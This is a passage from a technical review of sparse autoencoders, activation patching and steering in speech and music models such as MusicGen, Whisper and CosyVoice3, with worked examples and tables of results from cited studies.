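ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The offsets b and c are learned. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the activation space, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is an offset plus a sum of at most k of these directions. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

Suppose that the activations have two numbers, the SAE has four features, k is 1 and the offsets are zero. The encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction with x = (−0.9, 1.9):

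| Feature | Direction | Score | After ReLU | After top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.10 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1.05, 1.83), with a squared error of about 0.03. Without the top-1 rule, the decoder would also add D and return (−1.05, 3.73), with an error of about 3.4. The rule prevents similar features from both being used to rebuild the same activation. Training then turns B's direction slightly towards x, so over many recordings each direction moves towards the activations it helps to rebuild.

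Some SAEs add a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the activations, instead of using a top-k rule. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, note that this shrinks the activations. For example, if the true strength of a feature is 2, minimising (2 − z)² + λz gives z = 2 − λ/2, which is always too small. Features that never become active are another common problem. Du, Shi and colleagues add a second loss term that trains some of these features to predict the error the active ones leave.

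### More concepts than dimensions

SVD could not match the three concepts in the earlier example, which share two dimensions and lie along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE can give each concept its own feature. An activation of (−0.5, 0.87) produces scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero.

This works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because equal amounts of all three add up to (0, 0), the same as none of them. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions in this way. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) gives superposition as a common explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Music may be a hard case because a moment of a song has a key, a tempo, a style and several instruments.

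Music researchers knew long before the current work that sparse autoencoders can have more features than inputs. The 2017 survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* lists this as an advantage over PCA.

### From network dissection to clips and captions

Before SAEs became common, researchers named the units of image classifiers with network dissection, a method from computer vision. It uses pictures in which people have outlined and labelled objects, materials and other visual concepts. For each unit, the researcher marks the areas where the unit is most active and measures how well they overlap with each label. If the marked areas cover 100 pixels, the outline of a dog covers 120, and they share 80, the overlap is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80) = 0.57. The researcher then names the unit after the label with the highest overlap.

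Audio researchers have a similar method for single neurons. According to Aparin and colleagues, Wu et al. (2024; not the study of planning in text models) automatically generate descriptions of neurons in acoustic models and use them to make a model forget particular sounds.

The usual way to name an SAE feature is to collect the clips that activate it most and describe what they have in common. *AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen2-Audio, the audio-language model mentioned earlier. It ranks clips by the feature's average activation multiplied by the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token out of ten in one clip, and 0.8 on all ten tokens in another. The first clip has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.8, but the second ranks first because its product is 0.8 and the first clip's is 0.1.

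A second audio-language model captions the top four clips, and a text model summarises the captions as a name. Faisal and colleagues compared the names with the labels of a sound dataset. Ranking clips by the product of average activation and share of tokens gave an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.42 for average activation alone and 0.45 for share of tokens. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 concepts rated the names 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names given to the model's original neurons. However, the product favours sustained sounds, so the clips for a cymbal-crash feature would rank low because a crash takes up so little of each one.

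### What SAEs find in speech encoders

Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Each SAE has 6,144 features, eight times the number of dimensions, and about 50 are active at a time.

They first tested whether a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, finds the same features. Two features match if they are active on mostly the same data, by the same overlap measure as in network dissection. The abstract says that over half of the features are consistent, but in HuBERT this is true only of the later layers tested:

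| HuBERT layer | Features with a match in the second SAE | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

At most 180 HuBERT features matched a feature in Whisper. A feature's name therefore applies only to one SAE on one model, and another training run might not produce that feature.

Some single features corresponded to a recognisable sound, such as laughter, a sigh or a sneeze, and two features in HuBERT responded to the beginning and end of speech. Other concepts were spread across many features. To erase the spoken letter "A" while keeping the other vowels, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the total. They note that in text models, removing tens of features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender.

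Aparin and colleagues also labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, which gave accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT. This test is lenient. If 50 features were active and each had a random label from 39 phonemes, at least one would be right 73% of the time. Chance accuracy may be lower in practice, because not every feature has a label and they ignored weak activations, but they do not report it.

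Automatic naming worked better for non-speech sounds than for speech. The captioning model correctly suggested names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but it described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the captioning model's training data, which was mostly music and environmental sound.

### Naming twelve features from one example

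Lin and Xia reduced the naming required by using the fact that many musical concepts come in sets of twelve. They studied two music encoders, MuQ and MusicFM, and made three versions of each song, each a semitone higher than the last. They trained a separate SAE on each version but forced all three to activate features with the same numbers at the same moment.

The second SAE received the same passage as the first, but a semitone higher. If feature 7 responds to C major chords in the first SAE, feature 7 in the second should therefore respond to C sharp major. The next step is to search the first SAE for the feature whose direction is most similar to the second SAE's feature 7. If that is feature 52, feature 52 stands for C sharp major in the first SAE. Repeating this from feature 52 leads to D major, and after twelve steps the chain should return to feature 7. One labelled example is then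 enough to name all twelve features.

They found such rings for major and minor chords in both encoders. On a set of pop songs with known chord boundaries, the MuQ rings identified chord roots with a weighted recall of 85.3%, compared with 84.2% for a linear probe trained on labelled chords. For identifying both the root and whether the chord was major or minor, the rings scored 79.0% and the probe 81.5%.

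MuQ also contained an unexpected ring for key, whose features respond to the chord on the fourth note of the major scale, such as E flat in B flat major. Linear probes could also detect the chords on the first and fifth notes, but the SAE had no ring for them. Lin and Xia suggest that the probes assemble this information from other chord features and that the model has no separate concept for it. That is plausible, since Lin and Xia could infer keys fairly well from the chord features alone. But an SAE can miss something that a model represents, so the absence of a feature is weaker evidence than its presence.

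No one has tried the method on a generator, but it does not require a classifier. An analyst could run the shifted recordings through MusicGen with teacher forcing and train the SAEs on its activations.

### MusicGen

Singh and colleagues trained SAEs on five layers each of the small and large versions of MusicGen, using about 160,000 clips. Listening to the clips for even one SAE would take about 18 hours, so they automated most of the naming.

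For each layer they trained four SAEs, with 4 or 32 times as many features as dimensions and with k set to 32 or 100. They then discarded every feature that was active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the validation clips. This left 4,697 features, distributed very unevenly:

| SAE setting | Large model, total for five layers | Small model, total for five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many features, k = 32 | 23 | 0 |
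| 32 times as many features, k = 32 | 502 | 30 |
| 4 times as many features, k = 100 | 716 | 9 |
| 32 times as many features, k = 100 | 3,286 | 131 |

One SAE, on layer 2 of the large model, accounts for 2,344 features, half of the total. Singh and colleagues conclude that a larger model organises its representations so that interpretable structure is easier to extract.

The filter could explain part of the difference. A feature counts as active in a clip if it is active on any of the roughly 500 tokens. In the large model's smallest SAE, 32 of 8,192 features are active at a time, so an average feature is active on 0.4% of tokens. If those activations were scattered at random, the feature would appear in 86% of clips and fail the 25% limit. With 65,536 features and the same k, it would appear in 22% of clips and pass. The small model's SAEs have half as many features, so each feature is active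 more often and is more likely to fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because raising k also makes features active more often, yet the filter kept more features from the SAEs with k = 100. Singh and colleagues describe the thresholds as heuristic. The upper one is especially questionable for music, since a good feature for drums or piano might be active in more than a quarter of clips.

Some surviving features have obvious names, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and hardstyle techno. Others are easy to hear but have no standard term, such as a single instrument holding a single note. Singh and colleagues named these examples by hand and the rest automatically, using Gemini and a set of music classifiers called Essentia. Listeners who chose among the candidate names were more confident about Essentia's (3.96 out of 5) than Gemini's (3.19). But confidence doesn't show that a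 name is correct, and Essentia can only assign tags from a fixed list, which limits its use for discovering new concepts.

They chose Gemini 1.5 Flash because its names had higher CLAP scores than those from newer versions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because CLAP scores only weakly match listeners' judgments of individual clips, this may only mean that the older model's wording gets higher scores.

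To test whether features affect the music, Singh and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream while MusicGen generated from the prompt "Simple melody". They counted a feature as improved if the steered music was closer than the unsteered music to the feature's top ten clips, as measured by CLAP. In all, 268 of 1,071 features improved, with rates between 15% and 35% depending on the SAE. About half would be expected to improve if steering changed the music at random, so steering at this strength seems to have moved the music away from the target more often than towards it. They used only the maximum strength, and some features might do better with weaker steering.

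Singh and colleagues also ran a listening test with ten people. Each trial had an example of the target sound and three candidates: the unsteered clip, the steered clip and a clip steered by the same amount in a random direction. Listeners matched the steered clip to the target in 66 of 100 trials, well above the 33 expected by chance, and each of the others in 17. This confirms that some features control what MusicGen generates, which is what the researchers set out to show. But the features came from the 50 that CLAP had rated most steerable, so we can't infer from this test how a typical feature behaves.

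### CosyVoice3

CosyVoice3's language model processes text and speech tokens in one sequence, so a feature may respond to either or both. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features and sorted the features by where their 20 strongest activations occurred. They labeled a feature "audio" if at least 80% of those activations were on speech tokens, "text" if at most 20% were, and "mixed" otherwise.

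The proportions change with depth. Mixed features are most common at layer 12, where they make up 47%. At layer 20, 74% of features are audio and only 4% are mixed. At the last layer, 83% are text, which is surprising for a model that is about to output speech. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the activations return to directions associated with the text vocabulary. They also found that the recorded sequences were much shorter at that layer and consisted mostly of text positions, which could also explain the result.

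Gemini 3.0 Pro named each feature from its strongest examples, which were marked words for text features, one-second clips for audio features, and both for mixed features. The clips solve the problem of very short tokens, but each clip contains 25 tokens, and the feature peaks on only one of them.

They then tested each name by giving Gemini new examples, some from the feature and some from other features, and asking it to rate how well each one fitted the name. The AUROC is the probability that an example from the feature gets a higher rating than one from another feature, with ties counting as half. If the feature's examples are rated 8, 6 and 3 and the others 5, 2 and 1, the feature's example has the higher rating in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average.

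| Type of feature at layer 20 | AUROC | Examples of names |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent; years such as 1936 |
| Audio | 0.653 | laughter; the sound /k/ |
| Mixed | 0.558 | stutters in text and speech; the word "middle", written or spoken |

Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model to write and check the names could inflate the scores. If Gemini mistakes heavy breathing for laughter, it will name the feature "laughter" and then rate more heavy breathing as a good match. The false examples are also easy to reject because they come from unrelated features. A harder test would compare laughter with coughing or crying.

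The audio scores could also be low because the features have no clear meaning, the names are poor, or Gemini can't detect the difference. Text features have an advantage unrelated to CosyVoice3, since Gemini could read the exact word that activated them. A panel of listeners rating the same clips would help separate these explanations.

Steering gave clearer results. Koriagin and colleagues changed one layer-20 feature at a time while the model generated speech from 40 voices and 10 texts:

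| Feature | Measure | Baseline | Feature lowered | Feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | – | 0.791 |
| Speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 | 0.063 |
| Speech rate | Seconds of voiced speech | 3.96 | 10.57 | 2.75 |

They report that changing the rate preserved the spoken content. Changes this large leave little doubt that the later stages respond to these directions. But the method replaces each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and at layer 20 the SAE accounts for only 82% of the variance, the lowest of any layer tested. To separate the effect of the feature from the effect of losing the other 18%, the baseline should also pass through the SAE. Aparin and colleagues included such a baseline for Whisper and found that reconstruction alone barely changed the error rate.

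SAEs did not make known properties easier to detect in CosyVoice3. Probes for laughter worked at least as well on the original activations as on the SAE features at every layer tested. At layer 20, both probes scored an AUROC of 1.000, while the best single SAE feature reached only 0.695. The perfect scores may partly reflect differences between the recordings, because the laughter and neutral speech came from different datasets.

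### Measured properties instead of names

Paek and colleagues avoid naming features by predicting properties that software can measure. They trained SAEs on the vectors inside EnCodec and two other audio compressors, then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE features. They measured timbre by the spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency of a sound, which is related to how bright it sounds.

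Pitch was easiest to predict, with 75–87% accuracy over 66 notes. Loudness and timbre were each divided into 20 levels. Accuracy for loudness was 56–63% with EnCodec and 17–49% with the others, and accuracy for timbre was 17–46%. Adding a probe's weights to the SAE features changed the chosen property in a recording and left the other two largely the same. Paek and colleagues take the probes' accuracy as a sign that the features match acoustic concepts. But they don't report results for the same probes on the original vectors, so it isn't clear that the SAEs contributed anything.

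EnCodec may also be a poor fit for SAEs. Aparin and colleagues tried it but left the results out of their paper because the features were not sparse enough. Paek and colleagues report that between 55% and 95% of EnCodec features were inactive. Even with 95% inactive, an SAE with 16,384 features would have about 800 active at once, compared with 50 in CosyVoice3. A listener could not interpret a sound as a sum of that many parts.

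A codec's features show how it stores sound but not, by themselves, how a generator selects it. Paek and colleagues therefore applied their SAE and probes to DiffRhythm, a song generator related to diffusion models, at each of its 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. However, they had trained these tools on finished audio, and the early steps are mostly noise, so the readings from those steps may reflect the tools more than the model, as with the lenses in the previous section.

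*Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* assigns meanings to groups of features in advance. It splits an SAE on MusicGen's residual stream into two branches, one for the work and one for the performance. The training data includes classical works, jazz standards and pop covers, and information about which work each recording belongs to guides the split. The performance branch came to reflect who was playing, even though it had no performer labels. Steering along its directions could change the apparent performer while preserving the work. A list of unrelated features would not reveal this distinction between work and performance, but each feature within a branch still needs its own name.

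### Emotion in synthesised speech

Du, Shi and colleagues looked for emotion in IndexTTS2, another speech generator with an autoregressive language model. They trained an SAE on 56,000 generated utterances, one for each combination of 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices. Because the same text and voice occur with every emotion, differences in the features between emotions should not come from the words or the speaker.

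They score each feature by how much more often it occurs in emotional speech than in neutral speech:

selectivity = share of emotional utterances with the feature − share of neutral utterances with the feature

A feature counts as present in an utterance if it is active on at least one token. For anger, each of the top six features scored 1, meaning it was present in every angry utterance and no neutral one. Steering raises or lowers the top six features for an emotion together.

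A high score still doesn't determine what a feature should be called. Raising one emotion-related feature by itself increased average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder, with no significant change in duration. An analyst could call this feature "emotion", but "a higher, louder voice" would describe its effect more precisely.

### Comparisons with simpler steering

A simpler way to steer is to add the difference between two average activations, as Peng and Nuchged did with audio-language models. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for text models, found that simple baselines like this outperform SAEs. Singh and colleagues cite this result as a known limit of steering with SAEs. However, they don't test such a baseline on MusicGen, and neither do Koriagin and colleagues on CosyVoice3.

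Other audio studies have made the comparison. Du, Shi and colleagues tested a difference of averages on IndexTTS2. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ACE-Step, the diffusion-based song generator. Aparin and colleagues compared SAE features with an ordinary steering vector for reducing how often Whisper detects speech in recordings that contain none.

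| Model and measure | SAE features | Simple vector | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndexTTS2: accuracy of emotion, 20 listeners (0–5) | 3.22 | 3.10 | 1.82 (random features) |
| IndexTTS2: naturalness, same listeners (0–5) | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.22 (random features) |
| ACE-Step: automatic score using MuQ | 0.118 ± 0.019 | 0.104 ± 0.019 | – |
| ACE-Step: automatic score using CLAP | 0.070 ± 0.013 | 0.065 ± 0.011 | – |
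| ACE-Step: success of the edit, 32 listeners (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.32 | – |
| Whisper: false speech detections (lower is better) | 12% | 22% | 37% (no steering) |
| Whisper: words wrong in real speech (lower is better) | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% (no steering) |

The automatic score for ACE-Step measures how much of the requested change a method achieves for a given amount of damage to the rest of the music.

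SAEs and simple vectors work about equally well on the two generators. On ACE-Step, the SAE scored slightly higher on the automatic measures, but listeners slightly preferred the simple vector. On IndexTTS2, the SAE also scored just higher on the automatic measure of emotion (0.912 against 0.910 for anger). That measure is not sensitive enough to show which method is better, because it gave random features 0.892 even though listeners rated them far below both methods.

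The SAE's lead is larger on Whisper, but the SAE also caused slightly more transcription errors, and Aparin and colleagues report the simple vector at only one strength. A stronger vector might have removed more false detections while causing only as many transcription errors as the SAE. Strength matters, because tripling it for the SAE features made 98% of the words wrong.

So the result from text models doesn't automatically carry over, but there is little sign that SAEs are the better way to steer a generator towards a concept that already has a name. Their main attraction is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, and the two steering methods can be compared on those too. For each MusicGen feature, an analyst could take the average activation on its top clips, subtract the average on other clips, and steer with the difference at a matching strength. If listeners recognised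 the target equally often with both methods, the SAE would still have been useful for finding the clips, but its direction would offer no extra control.

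## Swapping activations and steering the output

A researcher can test whether part of a model affects the sound by changing its activations while the model generates. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, while steering adds a direction to the existing activations. Several teams have tried one of these methods on music and speech generators.

### From a guitar prompt to a piano

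Suppose an analyst wants to know whether one MLP block in MusicGen helps to choose the instrument. The analyst runs MusicGen on a prompt for piano music and saves the block's output at every step. Then, while MusicGen runs on a prompt for guitar music, the analyst overwrites the block's output a with the saved one:

a ← a from the piano run

The piano piece also had its own melody and tempo, though, and the swap brings those in too. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem. If μ(piano) and μ(guitar) are the block's average outputs on the two sets of prompts, there are two ways to make the swap:

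replace: a ← μ(piano)

adjust: a ← a − μ(guitar) + μ(piano)

Adjusting adds the difference-in-means direction, d = μ(piano) − μ(guitar), to the model's activations, where μ is the mean activation for each instrument. Steering adds αd, where α sets the strength. Peng and Nuchged steered audio-language models this way.

For example, a block might output only two numbers. If they average (2, 1) on guitar prompts and (−1, 1.5) on piano prompts, the difference, piano minus guitar, is d = (−3, 0.5). At one step of a guitar piece, the block outputs (2.4, 3).

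| Edit | New output |
|---|---|
| None | (2.4, 3) |
| Replace | (−1, 1.5) |
| Add d at half strength | (0.9, 3.25) |
| Adjust (add d once) | (−0.6, 3.5) |
| Add d at double strength | (−3.6, 4) |

Suppose the first number represents the instrument and the second represents the current note. Replacing the output discards the note, while adjusting it preserves most of the note. At double strength, the first number is so far beyond the piano average that the later layers may never have processed such a value. The 0.5 in d comes from a chance difference between the notes in the two sets of prompts. Any such difference becomes part of the direction, which is one reason an edit can change more than the analyst intended.

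### The interchange experiment on MusicGen

Vélez Vásquez and colleagues ran this procedure for four instruments and six genres, swapping each with every other. They wrote 100 prompts per concept from one template, which specifies a mood, a genre, an instrument and a tempo, and generated four seconds of music from each prompt. The small MusicGen has three blocks in each of its 24 layers, so they tested 72 components, one at a time.

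Replacing the output of an MLP block consistently moved the classifier's odds in the intended direction, while replacing that of a self-attention or cross-attention block mostly moved them the wrong way. With adjustment, replacing attention outputs had a positive effect, but a much smaller one than replacing MLP outputs.

Attention may still strongly influence which instrument is heard, despite these weak results. Self-attention carries information about the music generated so far, and replacing its output with an average erases that information, which could explain why adjusting the output works better. The word "piano" can enter this version of MusicGen only through cross-attention, but all 24 cross-attention blocks receive the prompt, so after a swap in one of them, the other 23 still receive "guitar".

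Editing the final layer's MLP worked best, and editing the first layer's worked worst. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues suggest that later layers compensate for early changes. But editing the final layer is close to choosing the next token directly, so it reveals little about how the model selects an instrument.

Instruments were easier to change than genres, perhaps because a genre combines many features. Adjustment worked better than replacement in the small MusicGen model, but replacement worked better in the two larger ones. Replacement had the fewest side effects in the largest model, which Vélez Vásquez and colleagues take as a sign that this model keeps concepts more separate.

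Most of the effect came from removing the old concept, and every edit changed much more than the two concepts involved. Removal may be easy because the block loses its information about the old concept, whatever replaces it. In swaps between categories, inserting average activations from a genre such as jazz into a run on a guitar prompt also clearly weakened the guitar. A useful control would be to replace the block's output with the guitar average. If the guitar still faded, averaging would be the cause.

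### Adding an instrument with probes on attention heads

Vélez Vásquez and colleagues propose editing only some frames, which might do less damage. Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) had already tried something similar on the large MusicGen model in *SMITIN*. They wanted to add drums, bass, guitar or piano, either when continuing a three-second recording that lacked the instrument or when generating from text.

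They trained a linear probe on each of the model's 1,536 attention heads to detect the instrument, using multitrack recordings with and without it. The probe's weights θ then served as the direction for steering that head's output z:

z ← z + α × w × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of θ · z over the probing data, which scales the push to the head's normal range. The weight w favours heads with accurate probes:

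w = [(accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)]³

If accuracies range from 50% to 90%, a head at 70% gets a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125, and the best head gets 1.

SMITIN applies this edit every fifth step and monitors the 16 most accurate probes. The edit stops when their median prediction passes a threshold and resumes if it falls below the threshold again. An older method, inference-time intervention, steers the best 64 heads by the same amount at every step.

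The table below gives results averaged over the four instruments. Fréchet audio distance (FAD) measures how close a set of clips is to a reference set, here real music, by comparing the average and spread of their embeddings from an audio model. A lower FAD means a closer match. Listeners rated quality from 1 to 5, with margins of error of about 0.1.

| Method | Time with the instrument, continuation | FAD, continuation | Time with the instrument, from text | Quality (continuation / from text) |
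|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.4% | 0.319 | 26.2% | 3.35 / 3.67 |
| Adding "add" and the instrument to the prompt | 12.8% | 0.350 | 30.8% | 3.27 / 3.61 |
| Constant steering | 49.9% | 0.420 | 52.0% | 3.28 / 3.55 |
| SMITIN | 23.3% | 0.336 | 29.7% | 3.34 / 3.80 |
| SMITIN at double strength | – | – | 39.5% | – |

SMITIN adds the instrument more often than a prompt does in continuation, but in generation from text its strength must be doubled to do better than the prompt. Constant steering is about twice as effective. It clearly worsens the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), but listeners to the continuations hardly noticed the drop in quality.

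The same probes supply the steering directions and measure success, so the measure could overstate the effect. Koo and colleagues therefore compared it with four outside classifiers and with listeners' judgments. Agreement was good for drums and weakest for piano, where the correlation with listeners was only 0.32 for continuations. In the most dramatic result, constant steering raised the share of time with piano in continuations from 0% to 85.2%, but that figure relies on the probes, which are least reliable for piano.

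Adding three instruments at once almost never worked. SMITIN managed it in 1.2% of songs, compared with 0.4% for a prompt.

In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) also vary the steering strength during generation, in a model that writes music as notes. They steer with sparse autoencoder features, where a weak edit may have no effect because the top-k rule sets it to zero. Their controller adds up the remaining error over time until the edit is strong enough to pass the top-k rule.

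### Tempo and timbre

In *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) steered MusicGen-Melody, a version of MusicGen that puts the text prompt at the start of the token sequence. Despite the paper's title, they added a difference-in-means direction to the activations rather than swapping them. A language model wrote 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last position of the prompt, then subtracted the average for slow from the average for fast, or dark from bright.

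Directions from layers 10 to 18 had the strongest effects. Facchiano and colleagues chose one direction for tempo (layer 16) and one for timbre (layer 10), and added it at every layer and every step with a strength of 1.25. They tested each on 50 new prompts:

| Target | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 | 6.76 |
| Fast | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 | 4.64 |
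| Bright | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 2,161 | 1.78 |
| Dark | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 1,077 | 3.49 |

These shifts are large, and reversing the direction's sign reverses the effect, which general damage to the model would not explain. Above a strength of about 1.5, the FAD rose sharply and the music developed audible faults. A direction from only ten prompts had a clear effect on timbre.

It is less clear that the tempo direction represents tempo. One of the slow prompts is "Calm acoustic guitar tune with a gentle, soothing vibe", and its fast counterpart asks for an energetic tune with a lively vibe, but neither mentions speed. The direction could instead represent how calm or energetic the music is, with tempo changing as a side effect. Facchiano and colleagues don't report whether steering tempo also changed timbre, or whether steering timbre changed tempo, though they could have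 easily checked both with the measures they had.

In some experiments, adding the same direction at every layer worked better than giving each layer its own. But for music written as notes, *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) found that separate directions were the most robust choice. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* reports that steering all 48 layers of the large MusicGen model equally made the audio noticeably worse. It instead gives more weight to layers with accurate probes and applies the edit at a random 30% of steps. There seems to be no general rule yet for where to add a direction.

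### Genre, with probe weights as the direction

Joe, Harshith M R and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, tried to move music from one genre to another in the small MusicGen. They trained linear probes on 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic and jazz, and used a probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction r:

h ← (h + αr) / (1 + α)

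On three of the four transitions, CLAP's score for the target genre rose more with steering than with a text prompt, such as one for smooth jazz with saxophone and piano. From jazz to rock, for example, it rose by 0.15 with steering and 0.05 with a prompt. From electronic to jazz, it fell with both, by 0.04 and 0.09, so according to CLAP, steering moved the music away from jazz.

Twenty-four people listened to pairs of clips and chose the one that better blended the two genres. Trained musicians chose the steered clip 74–81% of the time, depending on the transition, and the others chose it 60–73% of the time. However, the prompts that Joe and colleagues list describe only the target genre. A prompt for "electronic jazz" would have been a fairer comparison, because if the prompt asks only for jazz and the model produces it, listeners will judge that clip the worse blend of jazz and electronic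 music.

Dividing by 1 + α in the formula shrinks everything the earlier layers have added to the stream, unless h already has length 1. With α = 1 and an h of length 20, the edited stream is about half as long, and r contributes only 0.5 to it. Later layers then have more influence than usual, regardless of r. Dividing by 1 + α without adding r would show how much of the effect comes from the shrinking.

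Steering with probe weights can also cause side effects that steering with a difference in means avoids. Suppose activations are (L, L) for guitar music and (1 + L, L) for piano music, where L is the loudness and varies a lot. The difference in means is (1, 0). A probe can separate the instruments perfectly with the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the loudness. But adding (1, −1) to an activation lowers the second number, which represents loudness, as well as raising the piano signal.

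### Speaking rate: adding a push or setting a level

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, chose speaking rate, which software can change without changing the words, the voice or the pitch. They time-stretched 500 recorded utterances to make a faster and a slower version of each. They then ran all three versions through a speech generator with teacher forcing and took the difference between the average activations for fast and slow speech.

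Let v be that difference scaled to length 1, c the average for normal speech, and Δ half the distance between fast and slow along v. The position of an activation h on this scale is

s = (h − c) · v

Ordinary steering adds kΔv at every step, where k is the strength. Verdini and colleagues also tried clamping, which moves the activation to the position kΔ wherever it started:

h ← h + (kΔ − s)v

If Δ = 2 and k = 1, the target is 2. The two rules then treat different starting positions as follows:

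| Position before the edit | After adding | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |

This difference builds up in a generator. Once the model has produced fast speech, it tends to continue at that pace, and ordinary steering by addition still pushes it to go faster. In one very long sentence, speech from Qwen3-TTS kept accelerating with addition but settled at a steady pace within a few words with clamping.

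The team tested both rules on three autoregressive speech generators, including CosyVoice2, the predecessor of CosyVoice3. Each spoke the same 17-word sentence in 20 or 50 voices. At k = −2, strong slowing, the results were:

| System | Words per second (no edit / adding / clamping) | Words wrong | Runs that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.54 / 0.56 / 2.14 | 6.6% / 86.1% / 8.6% | 0% / 92% / 0% |
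| MOSS-TTS | 3.48 / 0.67 / 2.05 | 13.5% / 40.6% / 9.1% | 0% / 25% / 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | 3.44 / 2.13 / 2.46 | 7.3% / 55.3% / 16.2% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The table overstates clamping's advantage because it compares the two rules at equal values of k, where addition pushes much harder. Verdini and colleagues also looked for the strength at which each rule slows speech to 75% or speeds it up to 125% of normal, and at those strengths the gap mostly disappears. On CosyVoice2, addition slowed speech to 72% with only 1.1% of words wrong. When speeding speech up, clamping led to 17.6% of words wrong and addition to 4.1%, although addition fell short of the target. On Qwen3-TTS, however, clamping clearly extends the range, because addition could not slow speech below 85% of normal speed.

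The study has the most informative controls of the group. A direction derived from natural fast and slow speech also changed the rate, though more weakly, so the effect doesn't come from artefacts of time-stretching. In 800 comparisons, 36 listeners preferred the steered speech 48.2% of the time and ordinary time-stretched speech 40.8% of the time, and heard no difference in the rest. Steering made the voice somewhat less like the original. In the worst case, on a public test set, speaker similarity fell from 0.581 to 0.471. Even then, the steered voice was closer to the original speaker's than almost any other speaker's voice in the set would be.

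Few properties have such a clean transformation. No software can make a calm sentence angry without changing anything else. For accents, *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) has to compare accented speech with neutral speech, and the two may also differ in other ways.

### Readable in every layer, steerable in a few

Verdini and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could tell slow from fast speech at each layer, and whether clamping that layer changed the speech rate. In all three systems, the probes were nearly perfect at almost every layer. Clamping had no effect in the early layers, worked best about halfway through and weakened towards the output. Probe accuracy would therefore have been almost no help in choosing which layer to clamp. This supports the earlier caution that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

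Music gives a similar picture for some concepts. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* trained probes on SynTheory, the synthetic clips described earlier, and steered along the direction in which each probe's prediction is most sensitive. On the synthetic clips, the probes named the note correctly 85% of the time and the scale 96% of the time. The steered music was a different matter:

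| Concept | Chance | Weakest steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 8% | 23% | 82% |
| Chord quality | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Scale | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Chord progression | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The percentages show how often a probe detected the target in the steered music. The rise from 0.23 to 0.82 in the paper's abstract therefore compares weak with strong steering, and the unsteered figure may be lower. The result for notes is solid because a pitch measurement on the audio itself rose from 18.5% to 66.5%, compared with 36.0% for a prompt that names the note. Steering hardly worked for scales, although the probes identified them almost perfectly. Part of this gap may come from the probes, which were trained on synthetic clips and may miss scales in fuller music.

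### Audio diffusion models

Earlier work on image generators had traced particular kinds of content, such as written text in a picture, to a few attention layers. Staniszewski and colleagues looked for similar layers in three audio diffusion models, using methods adapted from language models and image generators.

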